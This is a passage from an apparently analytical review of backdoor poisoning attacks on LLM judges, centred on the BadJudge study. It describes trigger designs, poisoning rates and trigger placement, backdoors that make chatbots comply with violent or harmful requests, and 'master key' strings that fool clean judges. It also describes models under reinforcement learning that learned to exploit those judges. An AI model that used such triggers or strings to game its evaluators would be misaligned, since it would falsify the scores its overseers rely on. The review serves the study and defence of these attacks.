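These rises are probably due to chance, since it is hard to see why poisoning would make a judge better. The clean judge had 34 matches out of 80, which gives a 95% interval of about 32% to 53%, and two of the three results fall inside it. With an interval this wide, the test could also miss a real fall of several percentage points.

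Clean agreement after poisoning varies widely across the 18 rows, from 20.0% to 55.0%. It fell in all nine competitor rows. The paper reports an average change of −2.56 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 9.83. The changes in the table average −5.6 points, about twice the reported loss, with a similar standard deviation of about 9.7.

A developer with a clean version of the same judge could notice the drop from 42.5% to 20.0%. Someone who downloads only the poisoned judge couldn't make that comparison. They would see that it often disagrees with GPT-4o-mini, but the clean judge does too, so the disagreement alone might not look suspicious.

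### The study in a 2026 survey, and the lack of a replication

Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their April 2026 survey of judge security and selected 45 for detailed review. They favoured leading journals and conferences, and accepted a preprint only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations. Eight of the 45 works attack a judge directly, and of those eight, only *BadJudge* poisons the judge's training data.

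In the other attack that the survey places before deployment, the attacker rewrites the scoring rubric so that the judge still does well on standard tests but makes worse decisions in a chosen area. In the study of this attack, the judge's accuracy on questions of harmlessness fell by up to 27.9%. The attacker needs no access to the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well a poisoned trigger works.

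Al Masoud and colleagues call *BadJudge* the first formal study of backdoors in language-model judges and describe its results as alarming. They cite its findings of 20% score inflation under web poisoning, a rise from 1.5 to 4.9, and a tripling of scores at a 1% poisoning rate. They do not explain that the 20% is a share of the five-point scale, or that only one of the 80 answers received a 5 in that test. Their summary table lists the study as having "no explicit benchmark", although its questions came from MT Bench.

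The survey gives the share of toxic prompts that a poisoned safety classifier lets through as 89% in the table and 83.9% in the text. Both numbers appear in the original paper. The survey is a useful guide to where *BadJudge* fits in the field, but it repeats the paper's results without retesting them, so it should not count as independent support for the figures.

No one appears to have independently replicated the main experiment so far, although a small replication could easily go unnoticed. The closest related test is in *AutoBackdoor* (2025), which planted a backdoor in models that write peer reviews. The researchers built the poisoned records from 2,247 pairs of papers and reviews from past meetings of ICLR, a machine learning conference. Peer review is a kind of judging, but these were general-purpose models, and the clean part of their training data was 1,000 ordinary instructions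 with answers. The test therefore cannot confirm the scores that Tong and colleagues report for a judge trained on the Feedback Collection.

Earlier work on reward models supports the claim that a scoring model can learn a trigger. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes attacks in which a small set of poisoned examples trains a reward model to give the wrong reward when a trigger phrase appears. According to *GREAT* (2025), poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough in earlier attacks on reward models and preference training. Those attacks used other models and measures of success, so they aren't evidence for the rise from 1.51 to 4.90.

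The experiment would be fairly easy to replicate, because the models and datasets are open and Tong and colleagues have released their code. Training three judges with "cf" at each access level would take roughly 45 hours on a machine like theirs, at about five hours per judge. Scoring the same answers with and without "cf" would show how much of the rise depends on the trigger. Testing a second candidate with an honest mean near 4 would show whether the attack also works for a good model.

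## Which triggers work, and tokens that need no poisoning

Anyone who reads a few of the candidate's answers will notice that they all start with "cf". Tong and colleagues also tested two triggers they consider less obvious, a biblical writing style and a fixed sentence structure. Neither worked under web poisoning. With more access to the training data, each could make the judge give a 5 to more than 80% of the attacker's answers, but the results were erratic. Some short strings also get undeserved high scores from judges that nobody has poisoned, so such a score does not prove that a judge has a backdoor.

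### The three triggers

Inserting a rare word leaves the rest of the answer unchanged, but for the other two triggers the attacker has to rewrite all of it. Tong and colleagues did this with two existing paraphrasing models. STRAP rewrote the text in the style of the Bible, and SCPN rewrote sentences to fit a grammatical template that starts with a subordinate clause and a comma.

The paper includes all three versions of the answer about the two arguing teachers, each with the same feedback and the same false score of 5.

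| Trigger | Extract from the poisoned answer |
|---|---|
| Rare word | "cf In order to address this situation, I would first have a private conversation" |
| Biblical style | "make known to them my concern concerning the impact their disputation is having" |
| Sentence structure | "if they do, they will encourage them to find a middle ground" |

The paraphrasing models also changed what the answer says. The biblical version ends with a call for the teachers to "put on the whole armour of God", which is not in the original. The restructured version replaces the contrast between the two teaching methods with "traditional and traditional approaches". It is also entirely in lower case, with stray spaces before some full stops.

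These side effects make it hard to tell what the judge learned. A judge trained on the restructured answers could use the lower case or the stray spaces as its trigger instead of the grammar. The attack would still work if the candidate learned the same formatting from its own training data, but the experiment would have tested odd formatting rather than sentence structure. Restoring the capitals and normal spacing before scoring would show which trigger the judge had learned.

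### Results for style and sentence structure

The table gives the results when the attacker raises their own scores. The judge, the candidate's base model and the 10% poisoning rate are the same as for "cf".

| Trigger | Access level | Mean before | Mean after | Answers with a 5 before | Answers with a 5 after | Clean agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Web poisoning | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 47.5% |
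| Style | Malicious annotator | 2.38 | 4.62 | 11 (13.8%) | 68 (85.0%) | 23.8% |
| Style | Weight poisoning | 1.77 | 4.00 | 4 (5.0%) | 50 (62.5%) | 33.8% |
| Structure | Web poisoning | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 51.2% |
| Structure | Malicious annotator | 1.38 | 1.70 | 0 of 80 | 8 (10.0%) | 43.8% |
| Structure | Weight poisoning | 1.77 | 4.71 | 4 (5.0%) | 70 (87.5%) | 25.0% |

With web poisoning, neither trigger produced a single 5, and both mean scores fell slightly, whereas "cf" raised the mean by about a point at this access level. One likely reason is that "cf" is always the same two letters in the same place, while a style is spread across the whole answer and varies between answers. About 2,000 examples with honest scores may be too few for the judge to learn such a vague signal. The damage done by rewriting should, if anything, have helped the attacker, because a garbled answer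 no longer fully deserves its 5, which would push the judge to rely more on the trigger.

With the style trigger, the malicious annotator did better than the attacker with full access (weight poisoning), contrary to the expected order of the access levels. The 95% confidence intervals, about 76% to 91% for the annotator and 52% to 72% for weight poisoning, do not overlap, so the choice of questions probably does not explain the whole difference.

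The starting scores are a better clue. In the annotator's row, the clean judge already gave 11 answers a 5, and the mean was 2.38. In the weight-poisoning row, it gave four answers a 5, and the mean was 1.77. The mean then rose by almost the same amount in both rows, 2.25 and 2.23 points, so by that measure the annotator had hardly any advantage.

The starting scores also vary far more than for "cf". Across the six style rows, including those for the competitor test, the starting mean ranges from 1.29 to 2.38. Something other than the poisoning evidently varied between the style runs, and one published figure per setting is not enough to tell how much it affected the final scores.

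In the two weight-poisoning rows, style and structure both start at a mean of 1.77 with four 5s, although the two candidates write very differently. The match would be a coincidence if the clean judge had scored two different sets of answers. It fits better with the table's caption, which implies that the "before" answers came from an unpoisoned candidate, but one match is weak evidence.

For sentence structure, the order is as expected, but the number of answers scored 5 jumps from 8 to 70. The annotator's success rate was therefore 10% with structure, 25% with "cf" and 85% with style, so an attacker in this position could not predict how well one trigger would work from the result for another. Weight poisoning is more dependable, since all three triggers raised the mean score to at least 4.

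GPT-4o-mini's mean score stayed between 1.65 and 1.73 in all six rows, so better answers do not explain the high scores.

### The same triggers against a competitor

When the attacker wanted to lower a competitor's scores, web poisoning seemed to work with both triggers. The share of answers scored 1 rose from 62.5% to 82.5% with the style trigger and from 61.3% to 83.8% with the structure trigger. But web poisoning with these triggers also lowered the mean score when the attacker wanted to raise it, so the judge may be scoring more harshly overall, or it may give garbled text lower scores. Clean agreement in the structure row fell to 20.0%, the lowest figure in the main experiment, which also suggests a general change in the judge.

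At the two higher access levels, the backdoored judge gave a 1 to between 95% and 100% of the competitor's answers. The 100% was for the sentence-structure trigger with weight poisoning, but the clean judge had already given a 1 to 68.8% of the answers in that case.

All these results are for the point-wise judge. On the pairwise judge, the style and structure triggers failed even with full access.

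### Visibility and strength

Tong and colleagues regard rare words as the strongest triggers and the most obvious ones, and consider style and structure stealthier in practice. But people might notice an attack either by spotting the trigger in the candidate's answers or by seeing that the judge's ordinary verdicts have changed.

The published examples do not look very stealthy to a human reader. A stray "cf" could pass for a typing error in one answer. A school principal who asks about a staff dispute will notice a reply about the armour of God, and the candidate model writes every answer in that style. People may still take a style for a harmless quirk, and a filter that deletes unusual words would leave most of it in place. Even so, none of the three triggers was consistently the hardest to catch in the paper's detection tests.

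The style and structure triggers harmed the judge's ordinary verdicts more than "cf" did. Clean agreement fell from 42.5% to between 23.8% and 33.8% in the three table rows where the attack clearly worked, and stayed the same or rose in the three where it failed or barely worked. "Cf" caused no such drop when the attacker raised their own scores.

Averaged over both tests and all access levels, clean agreement fell by 0.8 percentage points for the "cf" trigger, 7.3 for the style trigger and 8.5 for the structure trigger. Tong and colleagues note that most of the outliers come from the structure trigger. They suggest that learning it interferes with what the judge has learned about other kinds of sentence.

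That explanation is plausible because subordinate clauses are common in ordinary writing, including good advice such as "If the pain gets worse, see a doctor". A judge that links this pattern to a 5 could give high scores to honest answers from any model. Almost nobody writes "cf" by accident, so a backdoor tied to it is much less likely to activate unintentionally.

If the triggers did leak in this way, the high success rates for style and structure triggers overstate how well the attacker controls the judge, and competitors' scores would rise too.

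They also describe style as the trigger closest to the best trade-off between success rate and clean agreement, but the results for the attacker's own scores do not support this. "Cf" was better than style on both measures under both web poisoning and weight poisoning. With the malicious annotator, style had a much higher success rate but also the lowest clean agreement in the table.

### Where the trigger appears in the judge's input

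An attacker could put the trigger in the question, the rubric or the answer, because the judge reads all three. Tong and colleagues tested "cf" in three positions, with weight poisoning and a 10% poisoning rate.

| Position of "cf" | Mean before | Mean after | Success rate | Clean agreement after | Who normally writes this text during a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.75% | 45.0% | The candidate |
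| Instruction | 1.46 | 3.81 | 60.0% | 38.75% | Whoever sets the questions |
| Rubric | 1.48 | 4.44 | 67.5% | 43.75% | Whoever runs the evaluation |

The judge gave 75 answers a score of 5 when the trigger was in the answer, compared with 48 when it was in the instruction, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. These figures contradict the researchers' claim that instructions are "just as vulnerable" as answers. With only 80 questions, the difference between the instruction and the rubric is too small to rank them.

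The rubric trigger still had a large effect on answers that did not score a 5. Those 26 answers averaged about 3.3, compared with 2.0 for the 32 that missed the top score in the instruction test. The researchers report no result for the reference answer, the judge's fourth input.

The answer is also the most practical place for the trigger, because the attacker controls the candidate, whose answers reach the judge in every test. To put "cf" in an instruction, the attacker would have to write some of the test questions. This might be possible on a site that collects questions from the public, but not with a fixed set such as MT Bench. A rubric is even harder to tamper with, unless the people who run the test copy one that the attacker has published.

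A trigger in the instruction or the rubric also can't benefit the attacker's model alone. It would raise the score of every candidate that answers the same question, so the ranking wouldn't change much. It would be more useful where a model only has to reach a pass mark, or where the attacker runs the test and wants impressive scores to publish.

An attacker can reach the training data more easily than the test data. Tong and colleagues point out that different annotators may supply the instructions, answers and rubrics, and any of them could be malicious. A developer who checks only the answers for odd words would miss a trigger in the instructions or rubrics.

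### Newer triggers: a tone of voice and an ordinary word

Later research has moved away from fixed strings, though the two examples here attack chatbots rather than judges. In *GREAT*, the trigger is an emotion; the researchers wanted a chatbot to help with violent requests when the user sounded angry and to behave normally otherwise. They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry messages, grouped them by similarity, and picked a representative from each group. They added these to violent requests in a preference dataset, where each record has a better and a worse reply, and swapped the labels so that the harmful reply was marked as better.

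The backdoor also worked with angry messages that were not in the training data. With 10% of the data poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 85.6% of violent requests that came with a new angry message. When the researchers trained the model with the single trigger word "SUDO" instead, the figure was 51.2%. The poisoned model also gave harmful replies to 28.1% of the inputs that were not meant to activate the backdoor.

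One of the tests used a training method that first learns a reward model from the preference data. The researchers measured only the final chatbot's replies, not how far the trigger changed the reward model's scores. The test is still a reason to think a judge could learn a trigger with no fixed wording, though the uneven results for biblical style suggest this may be harder in practice.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, used the ordinary word "dormant" as the trigger. The attacker first asks a harmless question that naturally leads to the word, perhaps about volcanoes or unused bank accounts. The chatbot writes "dormant" in its reply, which becomes part of the conversation. When the attacker then makes a harmful request, the backdoored model complies. The attacker never types the trigger, so a filter that checks only the user's messages misses it.

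The researchers trained four open models on 1,000 conversations each. For every poisoned conversation, they added a matching one in which the first reply did not contain "dormant" and the model refused the harmful request. At a 5% poisoning rate, the models complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests after writing "dormant", but they wrote it in response to only 22% to 60% of the opening questions. Zhang and colleagues chose those questions so that they could also study cases without the trigger, and they report that better questions raise this share to nearly 100%.

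The candidate in *BadJudge* also writes its own trigger, but only because the attacker trained it to do so in every answer. A trigger for a judge has to be something that the attacker's model writes and its competitors don't. A word that the question naturally brings out would work less well, because other candidates answering the same question would use it too and get the same high score.

### Strings that fool a clean judge

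All the triggers so far depend on poisoned training data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found strings that work without any poisoning. They discovered them by accident while training a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model began to write very short replies such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, a large open model called Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them as correct.

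This judge has a simpler task than the one in *BadJudge*. It reads a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response matches the reference. In one example, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100, so the reference answer is 71. The judge accepts a response that consists only of the word "Solution".

The researchers call such strings "master keys". They tested ten of them, including a blank space, a colon, "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word for "solution" in four languages. Each string replaced the whole response. None of the strings answers a question, so every "yes" verdict is a mistake, and the false-positive rate is the share of questions that received one. The table gives the average rate over all ten strings and five sets of questions, and the highest rate for one string on one set.

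| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM (7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The "80%" that people quote from this study is an average for the worst judge. Llama3-70B accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 95.1% of the questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. The commercial models did far better on average, but each accepted at least one such string for more than a third of the questions in one set. These rates may not hold for newer models.

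### Why a large model accepts an empty answer

A larger model is not always a safer judge. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had a low false-positive rate and agreed well with GPT-4o. The rate was higher for both the smaller models (1.5 to 3 billion) and the larger ones (32 and 72 billion).

In the first version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models sometimes solve the question themselves, then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. The judge would then output "yes" for an empty response because its own solution matches the reference. Al Masoud and colleagues present this as the root cause in their survey, but Zhao and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis.

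One of their experiments supports this explanation. When they removed the question from the judge's prompt, Qwen2.5-72B could no longer solve the problem itself. Its average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH set. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must be another cause. Leaving out the question is also impractical when the judge needs it to understand the answer.

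Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably help. It lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Retraining against master keys

The researchers trained their own judge, Master-RM, on 160,000 existing examples plus 20,000 new ones in which the response was only the opening sentence of a solution, such as a promise to find the mode and median. They labelled all the new examples "no" and made sure that none matched the ten test strings. Master-RM rejected nearly all of the master keys, and its agreement with human verdicts remained high.

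The 20,000 extra examples account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, an earlier judge, was trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the original 160,000 examples. That ordinary judge training had already reduced the average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the extra examples reduced it to 0.1%. They lowered the worst-case rate by more, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, then showed that testing only ten hand-picked strings misses others that fool judges. Their program searches for short strings that a language model could plausibly write and keeps those that change the judge's verdict from "no" to "yes". They tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the judge accepted at least one of the strings for more than 90% of the questions it had previously judged correctly.

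This figure counts a question as a success if any string in the collection worked, which gives the attacker many attempts. For one judge and one set of questions, the collection had 936 strings, and the median success rate for a single string was 30.3%. The strings also fooled Master-RM on 2% to 10% of the questions, so the retraining helped but did not remove the weakness.

The figures above are for strings that replaced the whole response. In *BadJudge*, "cf" comes before a complete answer, so tests that add strings to an answer are a more useful comparison. Judges are usually much harder to fool when the response contains a real answer. When Li and colleagues added their strings to a wrong solution, the false-positive rate was 58.1% for the specialised judge Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, and 0% for Master-RM.

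They also tried the strings on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores answers from 1 to 5, which is closer to the judge in *BadJudge*. The share of poor answers scoring 4 or more rose from 37.7% to 80.9%. This was a small test on one model, but it shows that the weakness extends beyond yes-or-no judges.

Filtering the input helps some judges more than others. Removing every string with special formatting or words such as "answer" cut Omni-Judge's false-positive rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text fooled that judge too.

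Retraining worked better when the examples covered different kinds of string. Li and colleagues sorted the strings into nine classes and trained Omni-Judge on a balanced mixture of the classes. Its false-positive rate on new strings from other model families fell from 30.4% to 10.0%. When the examples were drawn from the same collection without regard to class, the rate was 32.3%.

They also checked whether models would discover such strings without help, as had happened to Zhao and colleagues. With the original Qwen3-30B as the judge, reinforcement learning collapsed into fooling the judge in 5 of 10 runs on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K. With the retrained judge, none of the 20 runs collapsed. In some other set-ups, models still learned to exploit the reward despite the retraining. In all these cases of exploitation, the candidate found the weakness through ordinary training, without anyone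 planting a trigger.

### How to tell the two apart

A tester who knows the suspicious string can check whether it is a planted trigger or a master key. The tester scores the same answer four times: with and without the string, on the suspect judge and on a clean one. Let *S*₁ and *S*₀ be the suspect judge's scores with and without the string, and *C*₁ and *C*₀ the clean judge's. The effect of the poisoning on the string is then:

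*D* = (*S*₁ − *S*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

The first bracket is the string's total effect on the suspect judge, and the second is the effect it would have had without poisoning. The table uses invented scores for an answer that deserves a 2.

| What is going on | Clean judge, without → with | Suspect judge, without → with | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 2 → 2 | 2 → 5 | 3 |
| Master key that fools both judges | 2 → 4 | 2 → 4 | 0 |
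| Master key made stronger by poisoning | 2 → 3 | 2 → 5 | 2 |
| Suspect judge is too generous to everyone | 2 → 2 | 4 → 4 | 0 |

In the last row, the suspect judge scores answers that contain the string two points higher than the clean judge does, but the string doesn't cause the difference. Comparing the two judges only on such answers is therefore not enough.

The clean judge has to be the same model, trained the same way but without the poisoned records. Master keys fooled Qwen2.5-7B about eleven times as often as Multi-sub RM, even though the two have the same base model, so a tester who compared them might conclude that Qwen2.5-7B had been poisoned. The tester should also average the results over many weak answers, because an answer that already has a 5 cannot rise and a single score may vary by chance.

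For a style trigger, the fairest comparison is between two paraphrases of the same answer, one in plain English and one in biblical English, because the tester can't remove the trigger by deleting a word. If the biblical version is a worse answer, the clean judge will score it lower, and the formula will subtract that difference.

Tong and colleagues report *S*₁ as their "after" figure, but not *S*₀. Their "before" figure is *C*₁ according to the paper's text, but *C*₀ according to the caption. If the text is right, "cf" is not a master key for this judge, because the clean judge gave no 5 to any of the attacker's answers that contained it. If the caption is right, the published figures do not rule out a small effect of "cf" on the clean judge.

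## How the effect changes with the poisoning rate and the base model

In the main experiment, the attacker altered 10% of the judge's training records. Tong and colleagues also tried rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%. They write in their abstract that a single-token trigger in 1% of the data "triples" the attacker's score. In the paper's full table of results, the score rises by a factor of only 2.2, and the judge's clean agreement with GPT-4o-mini falls by half.

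### Results at five poisoning rates

The judge is again Mistral-7B and the trigger is "cf". The attacker has full access (weight poisoning), so at a 1% poisoning rate they choose and relabel about 1,000 of the 100,000 records. Clean agreement before poisoning was 45.0% in every row.

| Poisoning rate | Records altered | Mean before | Mean after | Answers with a 5 after poisoning | 95% interval | Clean agreement after |
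|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.03 | 4.54 | 61 of 80 (76.3%) | 66% to 84% | 22.5% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1.79 | 4.25 | 54 of 80 (67.5%) | 57% to 77% | 23.75% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1.99 | 4.93 | 76 of 80 (95.0%) | 88% to 98% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.95 | 4.43 | 76 of 80 (95.0%) | 88% to 98% | 45.0% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 2.04 | 4.95 | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 91% to 99% | 27.5% |

The attack did better with 1% of the records poisoned than with 2%, but the gap is only seven answers. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +23 percentage points, so there is no good evidence that poisoning fewer records works better. Both rates were clearly less effective than 5%, and poisoning more than 5% of the records gained the attacker almost nothing further.

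Either the mean or the success rate in the 10% row is wrong. If 76 answers scored 5 and the other four scored at least 1, the mean must be at least (76 × 5 + 4 × 1) / 80 = 4.80, but the table has 4.43. The main experiment used the same settings and had a mean of 4.90 with 75 answers at 5, which suggests that the error is in the mean.

The 1% result shows that a judge can learn the trigger from a small part of its training data. Attacks in practice may poison more than that, because an attacker with full access has little reason to keep the rate low. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that someone who slips records into another developer's dataset has to alter few of them to avoid notice, while a malicious developer can poison a large part of the data or even all of it.

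Tong and colleagues report no 1% results for web poisoning or a malicious annotator, the two cases in which an attacker would need a low rate. By the earlier estimate, web poisoning at a nominal 1% would put the trigger in about 200 answers and change no scores. Even at 10%, it produced only one score of 5.

### Whether the score tripled

The paper has two versions of the 1% result.

| Measure at 1% poisoning | Paper's text | Full table of results |
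|---|---|---|
| Mean before | 1.4 | 2.03 |
| Mean after | 4.6 | 4.54 |
| Mean after divided by mean before | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Attack success rate | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Change in clean agreement | about −5 points | −22.5 points |

The introduction gives a third success rate, 76.4%, which is probably a small mistake for the table's 76.3%. The gap between 81.2% and 76.3% is four answers out of 80, so it matters little.

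A mean score that starts at 2.03 can grow by a factor of at most 2.5, so it cannot triple. In the table, the score grew by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5 at every poisoning rate.

The candidate's answers seem to have been better in these runs. GPT-4o-mini gave them a mean score of about 2.5, compared with about 1.6 for the attacker's answers in the main experiment. The starting mean given in the text, 1.4, is much closer to the main experiment's starting means, so the text and the table may describe two separate sets of runs. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

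The attack was about equally strong in both versions, with the attacker gaining 89% of the available rise according to the text and 85% according to the table. The versions differ in how poor the answers were to begin with. Saying that the mean rose by about 2.5 points, to 4.54, would be more accurate than saying it "tripled" and would still describe a serious attack.

Al Masoud and colleagues repeat the claim of tripling and give a success rate of over 76%. The tripling comes from the text, and the success rate is close to the figure in the table.

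### What happens to ordinary verdicts

Tong and colleagues describe the loss of clean agreement at a 1% poisoning rate as marginal, about 5 points, and say that agreement recovers at higher rates. But in their table, matches with GPT-4o-mini drop from 36 of 80 to 18 of 80. The 95% intervals, about 35% to 56% before poisoning and 15% to 33% after, do not overlap.

The judge's verdicts on ordinary answers have clearly changed. Its clean agreement with GPT-4o-mini is 22.5%, close to the 20% it would get by picking one of the five scores at random. It may not be guessing, though, because clean agreement counts only exact matches. A judge that ranked every answer sensibly but always scored one point too high would have a clean agreement of zero.

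Clean agreement recovers to 45.0% at a poisoning rate of 10%, then drops to 27.5% at 20%. The main experiment uses the 10% rate, the only one of the five that shows no loss, so the main results for "cf" on their own make the attack look better hidden than it is at the other rates.

In theory, the loss should be smallest at 1%. In the simple mathematical model of *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a classifier relies less on the genuine signal as the poisoned share of its data grows. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes a similar trend in language models trained partly on gibberish, which predicted clean text less accurately as the share of gibberish increased.

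Chance differences between training runs could explain why the judge does not follow this pattern. Or 1,000 examples may have been enough to teach the judge to give weak answers a 5, but not enough to reliably limit this to answers containing "cf". The judge would then also score untriggered answers too high. The unreported mean score on those answers would help test this.

A developer checking the judge could mistake a 5-point loss in accuracy for the effect of a different prompt. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in several languages, the best and worst of three prompts differed by 5.5 to 9.6 points on average for a single judge and language. The comparison is rough because that study used a different measure of accuracy (macro-F1). A fall from 45.0% to 22.5% would be much harder to dismiss, and even someone without a clean copy of the judge could test other judges on the same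 answers for comparison. At a 1% poisoning rate, the published figures support the claim that the attack is effective, but not that it is stealthy.

### The number of poisoned records or their share

Tong and colleagues kept the training set at 100,000 records, so the number and share of poisoned records rose together. Their results cannot show which one makes the attack stronger. If it is the share, a developer can weaken an attack by adding clean data. If it is the number, 1,000 poisoned records would be about as dangerous in a dataset of a million as in one of 100,000.

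In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied model size and the number of poisoned documents independently in pretraining, the stage where a language model first learns from a huge body of text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used the usual 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and double the usual amount of text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

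Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

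Fine-tuning, the stage at which Tong and colleagues poisoned their judge, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the rest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the success rate. They summarised the results with a fitted equation, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples:

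ASR = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

As *β* grows, 0.86^*β* shrinks towards zero. Any *n* raised to a power near zero is close to 1, so the size of the dataset has almost no effect. By this equation, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that small changes to the data could lead to a different equation, so this one describes these runs and may not hold for others.

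In *SilentCall*, a follow-up from September 2026, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can run commands, to add a hidden harmful command when the date in its instructions fell in a certain year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. However, the clean data never exceeded 3,181 examples, so this study covers a much narrower range than that of Souly and colleagues.

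### Why the number may be different for a judge

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour. Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German with a success rate above 80%. The hidden command in *SilentCall* required about 1,000. Tong and colleagues' judge reached only 76% with 1,000 relabelled records, although the pairwise judge did better at the same poisoning rate.

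Part of the gap may come from the learning rate, which controls how far each batch of data moves the model's weights. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples at their highest learning rate and 90 at their lowest. Tong and colleagues trained the judge at one-fifth of the learning rate that Souly and colleagues used for Llama, so we would expect the judge to need more examples.

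The target behaviour is also different. Gibberish is a simple target because any nonsense will do. A poisoned judge has to keep writing reasonable feedback, and it has to put one particular digit in the right place only when the answer contains "cf". Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was much smaller than today's leading ones, and that their result makes complex attacks more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents would be enough.

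*PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark that plants unwanted content with just 10 poisoned examples, reports that attacks succeed less often as the target output gets longer. In this respect, a judge may be an easy target, because the attacker only has to change the score, not the long feedback.

*SilentCall* also gives a reason to be careful with the results at 1% and 2%. In its runs near the threshold, whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the random seed. Four runs with the same amount of data ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A judge trained on 1,000 poisoned records could be near such a threshold, so another run at 1% might produce a much weaker or stronger backdoor.

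Researchers could test whether the poisoning rate affects a judge when the number of poisoned records stays the same. They could keep 1,000 poisoned records and vary the clean ones from 10,000 to 99,000, with several random seeds at each size. No one appears to have published such a test.

### Three base models

Tong and colleagues repeated the full-access attack on two other open models, again with "cf" and a poisoning rate of 10%.

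| Base model | Mean before | Mean after | Answers with a 5 after poisoning | 95% interval | Clean agreement, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.51 | 4.90 | 75 of 80 (93.75%) | 86% to 97% | 42.5% → 45.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.53 | 4.81 | 72 of 80 (90.0%) | 82% to 95% | 27.5% → 27.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.45 | 4.69 | 63 of 80 (78.75%) | 69% to 86% | 36.25% → 36.25% |

They call Llama-3-8B the most robust of the three. The attack's success rate on it is 15 percentage points lower than on Mistral (95% interval about 5 to 25 points). The choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain this difference, but the choice of random seed might.

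The difference between the Llama and Mistral judges would barely help a defender. The attacker gained 91% of the available rise in score with Llama, compared with 97% with Mistral. The 17 answers that the Llama judge didn't give a 5 averaged about 3.5.

The clean agreement figures for Qwen and Llama look odd because neither changed at all after poisoning, while Mistral's changed by anything from 0 to 22.5 points in the poisoning-rate runs. This could be a coincidence, or someone may have entered the starting figures twice. The clean Qwen judge's 27.5% is also not far above the 20% expected from guessing, so hiding a backdoor in that judge is weak evidence of stealth.

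The comparison shows that the attack is not specific to Mistral. But it covers only three open models of almost the same size, all fine-tuned on the same dataset by an attacker with full access. Many judges are larger. *PRIMEAPE*, for example, includes two Llama judges with 70 billion parameters. Small fine-tuned judges may also not represent the judges people commonly use, since *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) finds most specialised judge models too limited for general use.

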